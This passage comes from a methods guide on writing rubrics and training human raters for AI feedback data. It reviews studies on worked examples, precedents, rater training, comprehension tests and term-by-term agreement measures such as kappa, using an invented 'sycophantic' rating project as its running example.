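An example's relevance to the item being labelled may matter as much as its difficulty. In *DEXA* (Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues, 2020), non-experts highlighted the phrases in medical abstracts that described a trial's participants, interventions or outcomes. Software showed the three most similar expert-labelled sentences beside each sentence they worked on. A worker labelling "Adverse events did not significantly differ in the 2 groups", for example, could see how an expert had marked "There were no serious adverse events". Individual workers' agreement with the experts averaged a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers who had only the general instructions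 and a few fixed examples.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of the examples, because Zlabinger and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to the two conditions. They took the 0.40 from an earlier project with a different interface and 403 workers, while 26 people worked with the new examples. Still, the pattern across the three tasks is plausible. After a majority vote among three workers, the gain was small for participants (0.70 to 0.78), where workers were already doing well, and large for interventions (0.46 to 0.76) and outcomes (0.35 to 0.69).

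Workers found at least one of the three examples useful for about 72% of sentences, and they agreed with the experts more on those sentences. For interventions, kappa was 0.67 when workers found an example useful and 0.41 when they did not. Some of this gap may arise because common, easy sentences are also more likely to have a closely matching example.

The evidence on showing reasons is weaker. *Closing the Loop* (2023) reports that people labelling sponsored posts on social media agreed more overall when they saw explanations generated by ChatGPT. The explanations were about the posts people were labelling, so the finding is only indirect evidence about worked examples. People who read the same explanation may also agree because it led them to the same mistake.

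### Precedents in place of rules

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes basing decisions on past cases, much as courts do with precedents. The paper argues that people interpret the imprecise language in rules differently, and that communities often leave some of their criteria unwritten. Past decisions reflect those unwritten criteria. Comparing two cases may also leave less room for personal taste than interpreting a rule does, and a record of which precedents each person relied on can show where two people disagreed.

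They tested the idea on two kinds of decision. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Sixty crowd workers, grouped by whether they had been targets of toxic posts or had only seen them, rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. A decision about a comment counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating counted as correct if it matched the average from earlier raters with the same experience of toxic posts.

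| Condition | What participants used | How the final decision came about |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The community's published rules, or a list of guidelines on toxicity | The participant decided |
| Binding precedents | 15 similar past cases with their outcomes, from which the participant marked those that applied | The most common outcome among the marked cases became the decision |
| Examples | The same 15 cases and the same marks | The participant decided freely |

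Binding precedents produced more accurate decisions than rules in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. In those four groups, participants who looked through the cases and then decided freely did not significantly outperform those who had the rules. In the fifth group, from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, participants who looked through the cases and decided freely did 20 points better than those who had the rules, while binding precedents brought no significant gain.

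The last two rows of the table cover the same participants. They may have recognized the relevant cases and then followed their own opinion, which would be a form of reversion. But the calculation also has advantages, because taking the most common outcome of several cases evens out a few bad choices, and when a participant marked no cases, it used the outcome of the most similar one.

The samples were also very small. The 23.3-point gain came from a coronavirus forum, where about three people in each condition judged a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang compared each way of using the cases with the rules, but they don't report comparing the two ways directly.

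Precedents had a further advantage that a rubric author might not be able to reproduce. They came from the same source as the correct answers, whereas a forum's published rules may never have described its moderators' decisions very well. When a developer stipulates a definition and labels the examples by it, the examples should already match the definition. Precedents also have to be correct, and someone has to recheck them whenever the definition changes. Separate research groups could build conflicting sets of precedents for the same term. Chen and Zhang see cases and rules as complementary, and using both seems better for a rubric term with a set meaning.

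### Evidence from automated graders

Several recent experiments on examples tested automated graders, so their results only suggest how human raters might respond. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave edited rubrics to two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They compared the models' scores with earlier scores from human raters, who had seen only the original rubrics.

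For each of three essay tasks, the researchers cut the 10 to 18 examples in the scoring guide to three, one each with a high, medium and low score. They added three examples for an instruction-following task that had none. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put every pair of items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

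| Task | Number of examples | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay | 10–18 to 3 | 0.437 to 0.387* | 0.576 to 0.571 |
| Essay about a source, general rubric | 10–18 to 3 | 0.695 to 0.687* | 0.700 to 0.699 |
| Essay about a source, rubric specific to the task | 10–18 to 3 | 0.629 to 0.644* | 0.666 to 0.680* |
| Following instructions | 0 to 3 | 0.536 to 0.585 | 0.470 to 0.578 |

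Without examples, GPT-4o did worse on the two tasks whose examples came with explanations, and both models did better on the task whose examples had only scores. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been more useful than the scores, though the type of rubric also differed between the tasks.

With rubrics that score each quality separately, adding three examples and some context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice in the argumentative essays from 0.452 to 0.554, but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Similar additions made little difference on the instruction task. The examples for that task did not answer the same yes/no questions that the model was scoring, while the example essays had at least been written for the same assignment as the essays being scored.

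Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, summarize this study as finding that representative examples and added context tend to help, while complexity hurts. That is fair as a general tendency, but it leaves out how much the results depended on the model and the task. For human raters, Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn in which concrete examples improved accuracy specifically when people lacked relevant knowledge. A rater who doesn't know the research meaning of "sycophantic" is in that position.

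Very short examples can help graders a little. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for judging long research reports produced by AI. In one experiment, they compared criteria with and without a few bracketed examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. They used an F1 score, on which 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well an automated grader's verdicts matched those of human experts. For met/not met verdicts, the examples raised the score by between 0.012 and 0.028, depending on which system had produced the reports.

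Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each criterion with extra qualifications and examples, and the match fell by 19 to 22 points. They suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. An author who asks a chatbot for examples should therefore check each one against the definition. Even with a good example in brackets, a rater might treat the named study as the only one that counts.

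Han and Kim show that graders can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. They found the parts of a rubric on which five graders disagreed, had a language model rewrite those parts, and added pairs of passing and failing answers where possible. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069. The graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change, and the method had no clear benefit on two other datasets.

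The choice of examples may partly explain this result. Han and Kim took their passing and failing answers from items on which all five graders already agreed, so the examples were clear cases and could not show where the boundary lies in disputed ones. No human had checked that the agreed verdicts were right. The experiment changed wording and examples together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

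### Patterns that raters may pick up

People can learn unintended patterns from examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 collections of questions for testing language models. Contributors had written the questions after receiving instructions with examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples for a collection shared one simple pattern of words, and 60.5% of the questions contributors wrote followed it. For one collection, about how long events last, every example began "How long", and so did 87.6% of the resulting test questions.

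Questions about duration often begin with "How long" anyway, so Parmar and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples. "How long" questions made up 38% of the duration questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. For a task about working out who a text refers to, the share of "What is the name" questions rose from 8% to 32%. The group was small, but the increases are large.

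The finding applies directly only when people write. Raters on Project Lily write summaries and critiques, and they could easily copy the phrasing or complaints in a sample critique. Raters who only choose "yes" or "no" have no phrasing to copy. Their label for a given answer is also either right or wrong under the definition, whereas a question writer can choose almost any form.

Raters could still learn a pattern that goes with a label only by accident. If every "sycophantic" example is a single sentence, they may start to suspect short answers and pass long ones. If all the examples concern false facts, they may not think to check whether an answer defers to a user's opinion of their own poem. Parmar and colleagues did not test this, but one would expect it if people classify by resemblance.

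Adding more examples is not enough. In five of the collections, the instructions had relatively many examples, yet the shared pattern was even more common in what people wrote than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, perhaps with a different random selection for each contributor. But raters who have seen different borderline cases may draw the boundary in different places, so it seems safer to show everyone the same borderline cases and vary only their topics.

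### Putting a set together

No study here establishes the best number of examples. Zlabinger and colleagues tried only three per item. Chen and Zhang estimated the effect of using fewer than 15 precedents by discarding the less similar ones. Results with only one or three were erratic. Some groups gained little beyond three or five, while another was still improving at ten, but no increase from one number to the next made a significant difference.

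For a term like "sycophantic", a reasonable starting set would be the three answers about the Great Wall, the repeated false answer with different comparison answers, and two borderline cases. This set is short enough to keep on the screen. Further cases can go in a searchable collection, and software can pick a few that resemble the answer under review. It would be sensible to retrieve at least one "yes" and one "no" each time, since a rater who sees three similar cases with the same label might simply copy it.

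Contrast pairs should come first for any term that failed the pre-test, because they address the misreading the author already knows about. The author can ask people to search for borderline cases, as in Pradhan and colleagues' method. The author should then try labeling the whole set using a wrong rule, such as "sycophantic means inaccurate" or "short answers are sycophantic". If a wrong rule gives the correct label for every example, the set needs another example that the rule would mislabel.

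Giving the reason for a rating is worthwhile in borderline examples, although the evidence that it helps is mostly indirect. The reason should name the feature that decided the rating and the line of the definition that applies, preferably in one sentence. For a clear contrast pair, a note of what changed may be enough.

The developer can also have raters mark which example an answer most resembles before they give a verdict. If a rater marks the cold acceptance and then answers "no", a reviewer can recheck that rating. This holds raters to the examples somewhat, as binding precedents would, but doesn't let a calculation overrule them.

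The developer has to hold back some labelled cases for testing, because a rater can get a familiar example right from memory. Zlabinger and colleagues divided their expert-labelled material by medical report, using 150 reports for examples and 41 for testing, so that no report supplied both. A rubric author should similarly keep both halves of a contrast pair, and any other answers to the same prompt, in the same set. If the instructions use the Great Wall example, the divergence items in the test should cover other subjects. Practice with feedback also requires separate items. The software that retrieves similar cases must not have access to the test items, or it may show a rater the answer.

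## Training raters and testing their comprehension

A rater can answer questions about a definition correctly and still rate by the word's everyday meaning. Suppose a new rater on the "sycophantic" project reads the procedure and correctly answers in a quiz that compliments don't count. An hour later, the rater marks a gushing answer as deferring to the user's claim, even though it corrects the user. The feedback data depend on whether raters apply the rule, which a quiz that tests recall doesn't measure.

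Projects often use the word "training" for several activities that do different jobs.

| Activity | What happens | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the definition | Raters read the definition and examples, or a trainer explains them | Nothing by itself, apart from the questions people ask | Whether anyone understood |
| Practice with feedback | Raters label answers and see the reference label and a reason after each one | Which parts of the definition cause errors, and whether errors become rarer | Whether raters will do as well without the feedback |
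| Comprehension test | Raters label new answers without help and need a minimum score | Whether a rater can apply the definition that day | Whether the training taught it, or whether the rater will keep applying it |
| Attention check | Raters meet an item with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to choose "no" | Whether a rater is reading | Which meaning the rater is using |

A careful rater who reverts to the everyday meaning of a rubric term will pass every attention check. The same rater can also pass a comprehension test that has too few divergence items, which are items where the everyday meaning and the rubric's meaning lead to different answers. Suppose a test has 20 items, four of them divergence items, and a pass mark of 80%. A rater who uses the everyday meaning throughout gets those four wrong and the other 16 right, and passes. Divergence items therefore need their own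 pass mark.

If a test has eight yes/no divergence items and a pass mark of seven, a rater who guesses has about a 3.5% chance of passing. A good rater who gets 90% of such items right has about a 19% chance of failing. Allowing a second attempt with new items cuts that failure rate to about 3.5%, but doubles the guesser's chance of passing to about 7%.

The test items also need labels that careful people would accept. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages answer questions about what Reddit comments implied, and found that apparent disagreements often reflected different but defensible interpretations. A comprehension test built from such comments would fail some people who understood the definition.

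A developer can't confirm who took a remote test. Cox's report on OpenAI contractors fired for using AI suggests that some raters might have a chatbot take it. The developer can check for this by comparing test scores with later results on divergence items hidden among ordinary work, but a rater who uses a chatbot for everything would do well on both.

### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mostly with people who rate employees. Two managers can watch the same meeting and disagree about whether the person running it showed good "leadership", because they have different standards. Frame-of-reference training tries to give raters a shared standard. The trainer explains each quality and discusses examples of better and worse performance. Participants then rate a practice case, compare their scores with the scores that experts agreed on, and discuss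 the differences.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined earlier studies of frame-of-reference training and three other methods. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the review with more than four times as many studies. Both reviews found that frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate, which in this research usually means closer to experts' scores. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, give the effect as d = 0.83 in the 1994 review and d = 0.50 in the 2012 one.

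The number d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, compared with about 80% for an effect of 0.83. The later estimate deserves more weight because it rests on more studies, and a gain of that size from a training session is still useful.

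The effect of training depended on which outcome was measured. In the 1994 review, training people to observe behaviour closely had an effect of 0.77 on the accuracy of their ratings and 0.49 on the accuracy of their observations. For frame-of-reference training, Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in behavioural accuracy (what raters noticed or remembered) and differential accuracy (whether raters put people in the right order on each quality). A rater who scores everyone a point too low can still get the order right. The low scores would do little harm when a rater picks the better of two answers, but they would matter if an answer needs a score of 5 to pass.

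Practice seems to improve raters' accuracy more than explanation does. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) compared the separate parts of frame-of-reference training with a control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The training content made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Explaining a term may therefore give raters the same slightly wrong idea of it, and a developer who measured only agreement would think the training had worked.

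Experiments by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the difference between knowing what job performance consists of and rating it accurately. They trained 85 psychology students in one study and 42 employees in another. Participants answered true-or-false questions about job performance and separately rated an office worker in a video. Teaching the components of performance and a common standard raised scores on the questions, but the people who received all the types of training together came closest to the experts when rating the worker's set tasks. No training improved the students' ratings of "citizenship", behaviour such as helping colleagues.

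Each group had only 15 to 19 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Students also chose sessions that fit their schedules, which may have made the groups differ. Still, a developer who tested raters only with true-or-false questions about the rubric would have seen knowledge rise and might have assumed the ratings had improved too.

Teaching raters to avoid suspicious patterns of scores is a poor substitute for teaching them what the terms mean. One such pattern is halo, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects every score they give that person. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and measures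 of errors such as halo and leniency. A rater who learns to give a chatbot's answer different scores for warmth and correctness may still misunderstand both terms.

The written standard alone may not be enough. Researchers gave people who work with search dogs a list of benchmarks for rating the dogs' performance, but *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* reports that the list was insufficient for at least some of them. The researchers suggest that these people might have benefited from discussing the levels and seeing examples of the differences between them.

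Training doesn't always help, though. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot tying, and found no significant effect on the assessment tools. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect. In medicine more generally, *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills* notes that supervisors who watch the same consultation can apply different definitions of competence, and that training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

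The best-supported lesson for rubric authors is to spend less of a training session on explanation and more on practice with feedback. In the invented project, a rater would label a warm correction, see immediately that the reference label is "no", and read in line 2 that raters should ignore compliments. The next item could be a cold answer that accepts a user's error about a different subject. Evidence from job ratings can't establish how many such items a rater needs.

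### Training people who label text

Labelling language is closer to rating AI answers. Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies in three fields. In one field, people decided which sense of a word a text was using, and in the other two they transcribed speech sounds or features such as intonation. Seven factors influenced the reported agreement, including whether and how intensively raters were trained, the number of raters, the number of categories in the scheme, and the method of calculating agreement.

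The meta-analysis supports training, but its evidence comes from comparing separate projects. A team that spends weeks on training may also write better guidelines or hire more careful people. The figures were percentages of raw agreement, which don't show whether the raters agreed on the right answer.

Controlled experiments can better isolate the effect of a method. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, collected about 68,000 judgements from online workers on subjective tasks of varying difficulty. They compared methods that select or train the worker with methods that change the process, such as a payment scheme called Bayesian Truth Serum. Under this scheme, workers give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common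 than people predicted.

Screening workers for relevant mental abilities and training them in basic categorization techniques both worked, and could improve quality beyond what the payment scheme achieved. This makes sense for a misread term, because a rater may try harder for a bonus and still not know what "sycophantic" means in the rubric. But the training taught general skills, so the experiment did not test how well people learn a rubric definition that conflicts with the everyday one.

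*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) describes "gated instruction", which combines an interactive tutorial, feedback on mistakes during training, and better screening. Workers trained this way labelled sentences to teach software to find relationships, such as the one between a person and their birthplace. Adding their labels to automatically produced ones raised the software's F1 score from 0.40 to 0.60. Earlier researchers had found that crowd labels brought only minimal improvement on this task.

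This large gain in the quality of the final product makes gated instruction a sensible model for a rating project. But the method both taught workers and excluded some of them, so we can't tell from the total gain how much anyone learned.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024), a study of offensive tweets, uses a definition of "toxic" that clearly departs from everyday use. A tweet is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly aimed at other people, so swearing at one's own mistake doesn't count. Raters score a tweet's aggressiveness by adding one point for each element that is aggressive in itself, such as an insult, and half a point for each element that intensifies the aggression, such as a rhetorical question.

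Two linguistics students each reported about five hours of training in these criteria. Another pair had no criteria or training and answered whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. Both pairs labelled the same 400 tweets.

| Pair | Judgement | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without criteria or training | Toxic or offensive | 76.5% | 0.52 |
| With criteria and training | Toxic or offensive | 92.5% | 0.75 |
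| With criteria and training | Level of aggression | 90.75% | 0.84 |
| With criteria and training | Aimed at other people | 91.5% | 0.59 |

The trained pair disagreed on whether a tweet was toxic in 30 cases, compared with 94 for the untrained pair. When Hou compared each trained rater with each untrained one, kappa was only 0.29 to 0.40. This suggests that the two pairs interpreted "toxic" differently, as one would expect if the trained raters were applying the stipulated definition. But the study had no reference labels, so it can't establish how often they applied it correctly.

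The study had only two people in each condition, so it can't support a general claim about training. Labelling 400 tweets gives a fairly precise estimate of how often these pairs agreed, but little evidence of how often another pair would. Both trained raters were linguistics students, while one of the untrained raters studied marketing, and only the trained pair had the detailed criteria. Any of these differences could have raised agreement.

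One trained rater said that judging whether a tweet was aimed at others had seemed straightforward until a group discussion brought out other interpretations. That question also had the lowest kappa of the three. If the discussion came before the labels were final, it could also have raised agreement. Such a discussion is useful to a developer before the main work begins, provided someone adds the resulting decisions to the rubric for raters who weren't there.

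### Screening and training at AI companies

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose and trained the raters for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that compared their judgements with the researchers' on sensitive content and on which answers were better. The test also assessed candidates' own written answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI then trained the contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In an earlier project on summaries, the company had also worked closely with its raters and given them regular feedback.

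The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time when choosing between answers. A separate group from the same suppliers, which had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. So the screening may have added little to agreement, though this wasn't a controlled comparison. The test might also have improved qualities that agreement doesn't measure, such as sensitivity to harmful content.

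Raters may need retesting when a developer changes its priorities, as OpenAI did when it later replaced helpfulness with truthfulness and harmlessness as the top priority. A rater who passed a test under the old priorities could keep applying them out of habit. The developer should give raters new practice items for which the old and new priorities lead to different verdicts, and test them again.

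In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow and asked raters about each rule separately. In one task, a rater tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. This makes comprehension easier to test, because an error on an item concerns one known rule. When raters only pick the better of two answers, a wrong choice could come from misreading a term or from weighting the terms wrongly.

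More recent research gives limited guidance on training ordinary raters, partly because some studies, such as the 2026 sycophancy pilot and Zhang and colleagues' test of rubrics, rely on people who already know the material. Their results help judge a rubric under good conditions, but a company that hires hundreds of contractors can't assume that new raters will understand the terms as well.

### Separating learning from selection

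A comprehension test can improve ratings even if nobody learns anything from the training, because it removes people who fail. Suppose 100 recruits read a definition of a rubric term and then rate items where that definition and the term's ordinary meaning lead to different ratings. If 60 recruits always apply the definition and 40 always revert to the ordinary meaning, two raters picked at random will agree on about 52% of those items ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). If a test removes the 40 who revert, agreement rises to 100%.

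Suppose the developer instead skips the test and runs a training session that teaches 20 of the 40 to apply the definition. Agreement rises only to 68% ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), although 20 people have learned something. A developer who judged the two methods by agreement alone could easily conclude that the test was better training.

If a study tests the same people before and after training, a change in their scores can't come from replacing weak raters with strong ones. Davis (2014) had 20 experienced English teachers score recorded answers from a speaking test in one session before training and three afterwards. In the first session, the teachers used their own criteria and had only examples of scored answers to guide them. The training then introduced the rubric, examples with explanations, and practice with feedback after each score.

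However, people may improve just because they have done the task before. In the experiments by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, participants identified what had happened in a film more accurately each time they were tested, whichever training they had received. A comparison group is therefore still necessary.

A developer can separate learning from selection with the following design:

1. Randomly assign new recruits to two groups before any screening. Both groups get the definition and worked examples, but only one gets practice with feedback. The other spends the same time studying the material.
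2. Give everyone the same comprehension test, without removing anyone.
3. Have everyone rate a second set of new items, including divergence items, under ordinary working conditions. Keep the ratings of people who failed out of the feedback data.
4. Compare the average accuracy of everyone assigned to each group. The difference is the effect of practice with feedback.
5. Within the group without practice, compare the people who passed with the whole group. The difference is the effect of selection.

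Invented results for 200 recruits show how to read the comparison.

| Group of 100 | Number who passed | Accuracy on divergence items, everyone | Accuracy, those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and examples | 55 | 60% | 90% |
| Definition, examples and practice with feedback | 75 | 75% | 90% |

Practice raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, and selection raised it by 30 points among people who had no practice. If the developer compared the untrained group's 60% accuracy with the 90% among trained people who passed, it would credit the training with twice its real effect. In this example, practice helps 20 more recruits qualify, but the qualifying group is no more accurate than it would have been without practice.

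Comparing only the people who passed would unfairly make the training look useless, because those who passed in the trained group include people who would have failed without practice. The developer should also count recruits who drop out, as far as possible, since a tedious course may drive away the people who find the definition hardest.

The trial needs a fair number of raters. If individual accuracy varies as much as it does in this example, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 5 percentage points with 100 raters in each group and about 11 points with 20. A real gain of 15 points could easily go undetected in the smaller trial. Adding more test items won't help much, because most of the variation comes from differences between raters.

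A developer that only needs accurate ratings may choose to test recruits and keep those who pass. This can cost less than teaching everyone, and it works for a term with a fixed meaning. But if nearly half the recruits fail, the definition probably needs rewriting, and if only a small minority pass, there may be too few raters to do the work.

The test may also select for something other than comprehension. *Frame-of-Reference Training Effectiveness* (2010) studied how motivation affected people's learning and whether they later earned professional certification. According to its abstract, very little was known about who does better or worse in such training. A rater may pass because they are patient with long documents or had a generous deadline, and then do worse when conditions change.

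### When raters have too little time or training

Raters' accounts suggest that some companies give them little chance to learn a rubric's definitions. The Communications Workers of America's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US workers who help produce and test AI, and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

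A union group carried out the survey with the campaign group TechEquity, and workers judged whether their own training was adequate. Their answers can't establish how many ratings were wrong. The workers may also have overlooked some gaps in their training, because people who misread a familiar word often don't realize they need help.

SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, whose writer had rated AI answers for several contractors, reports that the time allowed was too short for a considered result. It also quotes another rater, interviewed by the Guardian, who described "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits".

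Deadlines matter especially for stipulated definitions, because applying one takes longer than giving a first impression. In Hou's study, the two raters without criteria reported spending 4 and 4.5 hours on the 400 tweets, while the two with criteria reported 7 and 8 hours, not counting training. If a company set its deadline by how quickly people rate without a definition, raters would have about half the time they need to apply one and might fall back on the term's everyday meaning.

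Google's raters described working under pressure in 2023, when the company was rapidly developing Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. A Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews found that raters had convoluted instructions and as little as three minutes to check an answer. Contract workers without specific expertise judged answers on subjects from medicine doses to state laws. Google replied in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that its work included "rigorous testing, training, and feedback processes" and that it did not rely only on raters to improve the AI.

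The following year, Google reportedly stopped letting Gemini raters skip questions outside their expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the earlier guidelines told raters to skip tasks if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new ones told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. Google said that raters also gave useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but, when combined, helped measure how well its systems worked.

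Google's answer is reasonable if the form has a separate question about style. But if the only question is whether an answer is "helpful", a rater who can't assess the medical content may base the whole rating on the writing. "Helpful" then means something different to that rater than to a doctor, even if both have completed the same training. The raters' notes can help only if the developer uses them when it analyses the ratings. A simpler solution is to let raters judge tone and layout but mark accuracy as "can't assess".

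Companies can also discourage training by not paying for it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote workers in Europe and the US who train language models receive no pay for their own training. One worker spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place. In The Spinoff in October 2025, a former worker described stopping late one night during another unpaid training session, too exhausted to read the instructions.

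Unpaid training also affects who becomes a rater, because people who can't spare the time may leave before the comprehension test. Others may rush through the definition to reach the paid work. A developer should pay for practice and testing at the same rate as rating. It can then time trained raters on long and short answers without a deadline, and base the time limit on the slower raters among those who are accurate.

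## Measuring agreement term by term and finding out why raters differ

Raters who have passed a comprehension test and have enough time will still disagree about some answers. Developers often measure this disagreement with one number for the whole rubric. That number is a poor guide to what needs fixing, because raters may misunderstand one term and apply the others well. Two raters can also give an answer the same overall score for different reasons. If both give 3 out of 7 to a warm answer that accepts the Great Wall myth, one may object to the compliments and the other to the error.

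### Agreement by criterion

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper about software for grading with rubrics, reports agreement separately for six criteria. Its test set has 100 short chatbot conversations written by a language model, each with a reference label for every criterion. A second annotator labelled 50 of them using the written definitions and scales, without seeing the reference labels.

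| Criterion | Scale | Kind of kappa | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Ordered levels | Weighted | 0.87 |
| Satisfaction | Ordered levels | Weighted | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | Ordered levels | Weighted | 0.78 |
| Factual accuracy | Yes or no | Unweighted | 0.62 |
| Specificity | Ordered levels | Weighted | 0.57 |
| Response length | Too brief, too verbose or just right | Unweighted | 0.51 |

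The average is 0.69, which is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. A developer who saw only that figure would have no reason to look at "factual accuracy", where disputes typically arose because omissions were marked as factual gaps in one set of labels but not in the other. An extra line in the definition could settle this, such as "An incomplete answer is accurate unless the omission makes its remaining claims misleading."

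The scores in the table don't show that naturalness is a clearer term than response length, because the two kappas work differently. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The version used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The choice of kappa can change the score a lot. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded all 100 conversations for satisfaction, it matched the reference label exactly in 42 cases and was within one level in 85. Its weighted kappa was 0.65, but ordinary kappa calculated from the same labels is only 0.26.

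The kappas measure how well the second annotator recovered the qualities the conversations were supposed to have, not how well two people agree, because the reference labels came from the process that generated the conversations. One version of the paper calls that annotator human, while another mentions only a "second annotation pass". Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that they often leave unclear who produced the labels and how the process was controlled.

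Some kinds of criteria seem harder to apply than others. Rao and Callison-Burch also had two language models grade research reports against 931 yes/no criteria. The models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about depth or listing items. The researchers suggest breaking evaluative criteria into more concrete parts, as Rashkin and colleagues did with "supported". Human raters might have trouble with different criteria than the models did.

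Even a separate score for each criterion can hide a problem with one label. Gemini matched the reference labels for response length 81% of the time, but it recognized only 2 of the 14 answers that were too verbose and called 11 of the other 12 "just right". A table comparing one rater's labels with another's, or with the reference labels, makes such errors easy to see. For "sycophantic", a developer should also make a separate table for each type of answer.

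### The same kappa from different causes

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers for sycophancy. The stipulated definition and the everyday meaning give the same label for 80 of them, 30 yes and 50 no. The other 20, the divergence items, are ten cold answers that accept the user's error and ten warm answers that correct it.

The first rater follows the definition and the second uses the everyday meaning throughout. Each says yes to 40 answers, the 30 undisputed ones and ten divergence items. They agree on 80 answers, so raw agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is $0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.52$, and by the formula given earlier,

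$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = \frac{0.28}{0.48} \approx 0.58$$

If the second rater instead understands the definition but carelessly mislabels one in five answers of every kind, raw agreement is again 0.80, and kappa is 0.59. The developer can distinguish this rater from the previous one only by separating the divergence items from the rest.

| First rater | Second rater | Kappa | Agreement on the 80 ordinary items | Agreement on the 20 divergence items | Second rater's accuracy on divergence items |
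|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the definition | Reverts | 0.58 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the definition | Careless | 0.59 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reverts | Reverts | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, as with the four Great Wall answers, kappa is perfect even though both raters are wrong on every divergence item. Only comparing their ratings with reference labels can show these errors.

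The same is true of a larger group. Two raters picked at random will agree on 68% of divergence items ($0.2^2 + 0.8^2$) whether 20% or 80% of raters always revert. A developer who raised the share of raters following the definition from 20% to 80% would therefore see no change in agreement on these items, even though four times as many labels would follow it.

### Rare labels and uncertain scores

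Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters each label 95% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 90.5% of answers whether sycophancy is common or rare, but kappa will be very different in the two cases.

| | Half the answers are sycophantic | 4% of the answers are sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 84% |
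| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| When one rater says yes, the other agrees | 90.5% | 45% |
| When one rater says no, the other agrees | 90.5% | 95% |

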